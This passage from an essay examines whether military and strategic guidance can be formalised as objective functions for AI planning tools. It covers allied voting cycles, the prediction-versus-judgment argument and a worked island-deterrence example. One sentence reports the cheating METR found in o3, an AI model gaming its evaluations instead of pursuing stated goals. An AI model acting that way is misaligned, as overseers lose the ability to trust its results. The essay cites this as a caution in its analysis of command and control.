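More control can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the MIT experiment, operators who could combine priorities rated their own performance highest, though they did no better overall than the others. They didn't trust the planner blindly, and one complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." But a commander who has adjusted the weights himself may be less likely to question the result, and his confidence is poor evidence that the objective is right.

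CADET's users also had difficulty reading its tables, even though the format was familiar. The researchers suspected that such a table is useful shorthand for the person who writes it but hard for anyone else to follow. If so, the retired officer may have changed only 2 to 3 per cent of the entries either because the plans needed little correction or because their errors were hard to see.

A staff can test its checks by planting errors in the objective during exercises. Someone removes a measure, reverses the sign of a weight or moves a boundary, and the officers who review the plan do not know which cases have been altered. The share of planted errors they miss gives the commander a rough idea of what share of real errors they would miss.

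## Whether strategic guidance can be formalised at all

All of these checks need a commander who can say whether a plan is what he wanted, but with strategic guidance there may be no such person. Strategic guidance is the direction that governments, alliances and their most senior headquarters give about what a war or confrontation is for, in phrases such as "deter without escalating" or "restore stability". A battalion commander can explain "fit to continue" by naming a percentage, but if twelve governments have agreed on the word "stability", none of them can define it for the rest.

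### What changes above the battalion

Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, describes the operational level of command, where a headquarters turns strategic aims into tasks for the fighting units. While a tactical unit concentrates on one task, an operational headquarters runs several efforts at once, alongside allies, other government departments and aid organisations. Reinforcing one effort may bring a local success while another runs out of strength, so the headquarters can't score the efforts separately.

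Authority is also divided. Fischhoff and Johnson, in *The Possibility of Distributed Decision Making*, treat military command and foreign affairs as cases in which several people or groups each hold part of the information and part of the authority. Even if each of them had a perfect objective function, the group might not have one. Suppose three allies vote on how to handle a tense border, and rank the options like this:

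- Ally X: reinforce, patrol, negotiate
- Ally Y: patrol, negotiate, reinforce
- Ally Z: negotiate, reinforce, patrol

Of three allies, X and Z prefer reinforcing to patrolling, X and Y prefer patrolling to negotiating, and Y and Z prefer negotiating to reinforcing. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle. An objective function gives each option one number, and numbers can't be ranked in a cycle, so no objective function can reproduce the majority's preferences. The allies can break the cycle by letting one of them decide, but that is a political arrangement that a translator can't derive from their preferences.

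Allies often agree on a phrase because each can read it in its own way. One government may take "restore stability" to mean that the present regime survives, and another that the fighting stops. A battalion commander can clarify a vague phrase when the translator asks, but asking twelve governments what they mean by "stability" could end the agreement.

Aims also change during a war. In June 1950 the UN Security Council recommended that members help South Korea repel the North's attack and restore peace and security in the area. By October the North Korean army was in retreat, and the General Assembly recommended all appropriate steps to ensure "conditions of stability throughout Korea". The United States took this as permission to advance into the North. After China intervened, Washington settled for ending the war near the original border. A planner's objective set in June would have needed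 rewriting by October and again by the new year.

Strategic outcomes also depend on what an adversary believes, unlike the load a bridge can carry. A brigade at the border deters a neighbour only if the neighbour concludes that its own attack would fail, and the neighbour might instead conclude that the brigade is about to attack.

There are few comparable cases to learn from. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, notes that the events they deal with are rare enough to make statistical evaluation difficult. Suppose a government has made the same kind of threat in ten past crises and none led to war. Even if the crises were alike and independent, the true risk of war could be as high as 26 per cent, because at that risk ten crises in a row would still pass without war about one time in twenty. For 300 safe convoy runs, which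 are much more alike than crises, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1 per cent.

### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes people more important in war. They had already set out the steps in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), which run roughly as follows:

1. A decision has four parts: data, prediction, judgment and action.
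2. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper. "Prediction" here means filling in missing information, so it covers recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting a battle.
3. Judgment, which means specifying the payoffs, is a separate task that prediction can't do.
4. A machine can take over a decision completely only if people can fix the judgment in advance.
5. In war, reliable data are scarce and judgment is difficult and controversial.
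6. When something becomes cheaper, its complements become more valuable, as cheap bread raises the demand for butter. Armies that use more AI will therefore need more human judgment.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) illustrates the third step with a weather forecast. A program can predict the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you dislike carrying one. Goldfarb and Lindsay regard defining the utility function (their term for the objective function) as the supreme act of judgment. In military terms, this means stating the objectives and the limits on the use of force.

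The scarcity of data in the fifth step is a practical problem that better sensors, records and simulators would reduce. The third step concerns values, which data cannot settle. The fourth step involves both kinds of problem. More work helps if people cannot fix a judgment in advance because there are too many situations to list, but not if they disagree about what they want.

Language models complicate the third step. If a minister asks one how many soldiers an island is worth, it can produce a number and reasons for it. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the number is a prediction of what people would say, and it may be a good one. But no voter or parliament gave the model the authority to decide. The third step therefore still holds, though it now depends more on who is entitled to set the payoffs than on what a machine can write.

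Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how plentiful the data are and how hard the judgment is. Logistics has plenty of data and clear goals, so it suits automation. Planning has plenty of data but requires difficult judgments, so people and machines should share it. People do better at strategy and command, where the data are poor and the judgments difficult. The dangerous combination is a clear goal with poor data, which may lead a weapon to fire on civilians. A precise formula for "restore stability" makes the goal look clear without improving the data, so a task that belongs with people may start to look suitable for a machine.

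Lindsay's 2023 article also tests war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed for tasks that suit machine learning. The last column of the table classifies each difficulty by what is missing.

| Condition for automation | Difficulty in war, according to Lindsay | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Hundreds of factors interact | Knowledge |
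| Large sets of examples | Each war has many unique features | Data |
| Clear goals and measures | Goals are ambiguous, contested and changing | Agreement on values |
| No long reasoning from common sense | Most command decisions depend on it | Ability |
| No need to explain the decision | Commanders must justify decisions, sometimes in court | Accountability |
| Tolerance for error | Often present, but not in nuclear operations or hostage rescues | A choice of how much error to accept |
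| A stable problem | Both sides keep adapting | Data that stay valid |
| No physical skill | Soldiers move, fight and repair things | Machinery |

Several of these difficulties may shrink. The fourth is probably less serious than it was in 2023, because language models draw on far more background knowledge than earlier military software did. The third will not shrink in the same way, because it comes from people wanting different things. Lindsay adds that armed forces with unclear goals tend to fall back on measuring their own performance, as American headquarters did in Vietnam.

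The same article includes an older argument about checking software. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the software for Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. He argued that the programmers would have to guess what enemy missiles and decoys looked like, that the enemy could change them on the day of an attack, and that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. He added that even if he had a proof that the software was correct, he wouldn't know what it meant, because nobody could specify what the software was supposed to do. A proof that a controller satisfies a formula for "stability" has the same problem.

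### Reasoning from clues

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past examples, while war demands abduction, which finds the most plausible explanation for incomplete evidence. For example, if the guns across the river fall silent, the enemy may have withdrawn, run out of shells or set a trap, and the commander has to pick an explanation that she cannot get from a table of past frequencies. They conclude that AI will be of limited use in both tactical and strategic command, and that neither more data nor more computing power will change this.

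Their premise concerns reasoning, which is a separate problem from values. A perfect explanation of why the guns were silent would still not determine how many soldiers to risk on the crossing. A planner could also misjudge the enemy even if the government had agreed on every payoff.

The premise is also open to doubt, because how a program learned doesn't settle what it can do afterwards. A language model that learned from examples can list and rank explanations for the silent guns, and researchers could compare its ranking with those of experienced officers. If the model did as well as the officers on new cases, it would matter little whether its method counted as abduction.

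In a note, *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* names undecidability as the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every instance of it. Hunter and Bowen cite a 2019 proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering can imitate any computer, so no program can work out the winner from every possible position. People have no known way round this limit either, but they still play the game well. A planner only needs to do better than the available alternatives on the cases it meets, and undecidability doesn't rule that out.

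### The case for writing it down

In *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, Kott and Alberts (2017) argue that human commanders tend to be vague about their intent, leave assumptions unspoken and interpret priorities to suit themselves. A machine needs formally stated goals and priorities, and it can detect conflicts between them. Kott and Alberts expect people to find this precision "difficult and infuriating". They don't test their argument experimentally, and their expectation that machines will stick to stated goals looks optimistic given the cheating that METR found in o3. But finding conflicts between written constraints doesn't depend on a machine's honesty, because a conventional solver can do it.

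The alternative to a formal objective is a human reader, who also makes mistakes. Shattuck's battalion commanders rejected nearly half of their own subordinates' responses, and the amateur readers in the Risk study did little better than chance on goals. Senior officials make such mistakes too. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the planned landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba a "fair" chance of success, meaning that it would more likely fail. A number would have been harder to misread, and *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, 2018) relays one participant's view that the misreading of "fair" was among the project's key misunderstandings.

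Numbers from officials need checking too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found its national security officials "overwhelmingly overconfident", so a planner that uses their probabilities without adjustment will produce overconfident estimates as well. However, the officials rarely state their uncertainty explicitly, and nobody can correct a vague estimate. If they gave a figure such as "80 per cent" each time, someone could later count how often they were right.

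Formal objectives have also been tested on smaller problems within a campaign. In *JUDGE* (Miller, Kaplan and Edwards, 1967), people judged how much destroying each target was worth, and a program decided which requests for air support to grant based on that value, the chance of destroying the target and the number of flights left before resupply. In a war game with experienced military personnel, the program gained considerably more expected utility than a simulation of the existing system. This suggests that a program can apply people's stated values more consistently than a busy headquarters, but it can't show that the values were right, because the program was graded by its own objective.

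A forecast may need such values before anyone acts on it. CNAS (2017), a Washington research institute, reports that forecasting tournaments helped the US State Department decide how much to invest in technology for manually clearing drug crops in Colombia. The forecasts had the most effect when they differed from the office's consensus and came with a framework for converting numbers into hard-to-measure benefits.

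### "Deter without escalating" as an objective

Suppose a government fears that a neighbour will seize one of its islands, and its guidance to the armed forces is to deter without escalating. It can send a brigade, patrols or nothing. The neighbour may be an opportunist that wants the island, or it may mainly fear being attacked. These invented figures give the chances of a seizure and of a wider war over the next year.

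| Plan | Seizure, opportunist | Seizure, fearful | War, opportunist | War, fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a brigade | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Send patrols | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Send nothing | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Taken literally, "without escalating" is a constraint that allows no chance of war, and no plan meets it. Even sending nothing leaves a chance of 1 per cent. A more workable objective is to choose the plan with the lowest value of

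(chance of seizure) + *k* × (chance of war)

where *k* is how many times worse a war would be than losing the island. If the two kinds of neighbour are equally likely, the brigade scores 0.05 + 0.06*k*, patrols score 0.15 + 0.03*k* and sending nothing scores 0.30 + 0.01*k*. The brigade is best when *k* is below about 3.3, patrols are best between there and 7.5, and sending nothing is best above 7.5.

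The government's beliefs about its neighbour matter just as much. When *k* is 5, the planner recommends sending nothing if the chance that the neighbour is an opportunist is 0.1, patrols if it is 0.5 and the brigade if it is 0.9. Intelligence officers might narrow this range by intercepting messages or watching where the neighbour puts its landing craft, but they could not find *k* this way.

Choosing *k* is therefore the most obvious political choice, and it is harder when several governments are involved. The island's owner might set *k* at 2, which favours sending the brigade, while an ally within range of the neighbour's missiles might set it at 10, which favours sending nothing. Averaging the two gives 6, so the planner recommends patrols, neither government's first choice. That may be a fair compromise, but giving the two governments equal weight is itself a political decision.

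Before anyone can write the formula, ministers also have to say whether a collision between patrol boats or a cyberattack on a port counts as escalation. They may not want to, because a government that has defined escalation in advance finds it harder to overlook an incident. They must also decide how many years the formula should cover, since a brigade that deters the neighbour this year may also lead it to build a larger army over the next ten.

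The neighbour may also exploit the formula. If it discovers that *k* is 10, it can expect to find the island undefended. It could pretend to be frightened, so that the planner revises its estimate and keeps the brigade at home. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect such behaviour, because an adversary facing a machine that is good at one problem has a reason to change the problem or corrupt the data. The risk is much smaller for a battalion's objective, which is usually obsolete by the next day.

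The sceptics are right that no data would fill these gaps, but writing the objective was still useful. Two allies who put *k* at 4 and at 7 disagree about how bad a war would be, but both should send patrols, so they don't need to settle the disagreement. Values of 2 and 10 would lead to different plans, so the allies would need to talk before anyone runs the planner. A staff can leave *k* blank and use the formula to list the open questions and the answers that would change the plan. The formula becomes dangerous when someone fills in *k* to make the software run and the ministers never learn that they had a choice.

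### What the commander still decides

Most of the recent military writing on this subject gives AI a supporting role. Hochfellner expects it to support and even imitate parts of operational planning, but wants human decisions to take precedence. He proposes planning exercises with compulsory periods of reflection, to counter people's tendency to accept whatever a machine recommends. Gallitelli (2025) treats AI as a tool for the staff and leaves the final decision to the commander. *From Reliability to Fit*, from the US Army War College, looks for command structures that preserve human judgment as the Army connects its data in a system called Next Generation Command and Control. The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as knowing when commanders should trust conclusions that machines helped to produce.

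Hepworth and colleagues would give machines more freedom. They think "meaningful human control", a phrase common in debates about autonomous weapons, assumes machines with little autonomy and people who supervise every step. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, in which people would command a machine rather than direct its actions. People would still supply the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, which a translator can't fill in alone. The proposal therefore makes the quality of the translation more important.

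According to an article from CSIS, another Washington research institute, the boundary between prediction and judgment probably won't hold in practice, and the machine's analysis and the human decision will probably merge into a continuum. The ranked lists in the Air Force's DASH trials show how this could happen, because the ranking applies somebody's payoffs before an officer makes the final decision.

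A rule that people make the final decision is therefore too weak. Kott and Alberts suggest a more detailed division, based on what people and machines do well. Machines would handle large volumes of data, search widely for solutions and adjust plans quickly when the situation changes, while people would negotiate, build trust and deal with the politics of competing solutions. Some of Kott and Alberts's reasons are now dated, since language models can explain themselves fluently, though not always accurately. The division also shouldn't rest on competence alone, because a minister would still have to answer for the war even if a model could one day guess the best *k* more reliably.

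For the island, this suggests that the planner should estimate the chances, search for plans and find where a change in *k* would change the recommendation. The government should define escalation, set *k* or a range for it, and decide whose preferences count. The commander has to notice when the guidance leaves one of these choices open and refer it back to the government, because a planner with a default value won't. Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues quote it, gives a commander responsibility, authority and accountability, but she can hardly be accountable for a value of *k* that a software supplier chose and nobody showed her.
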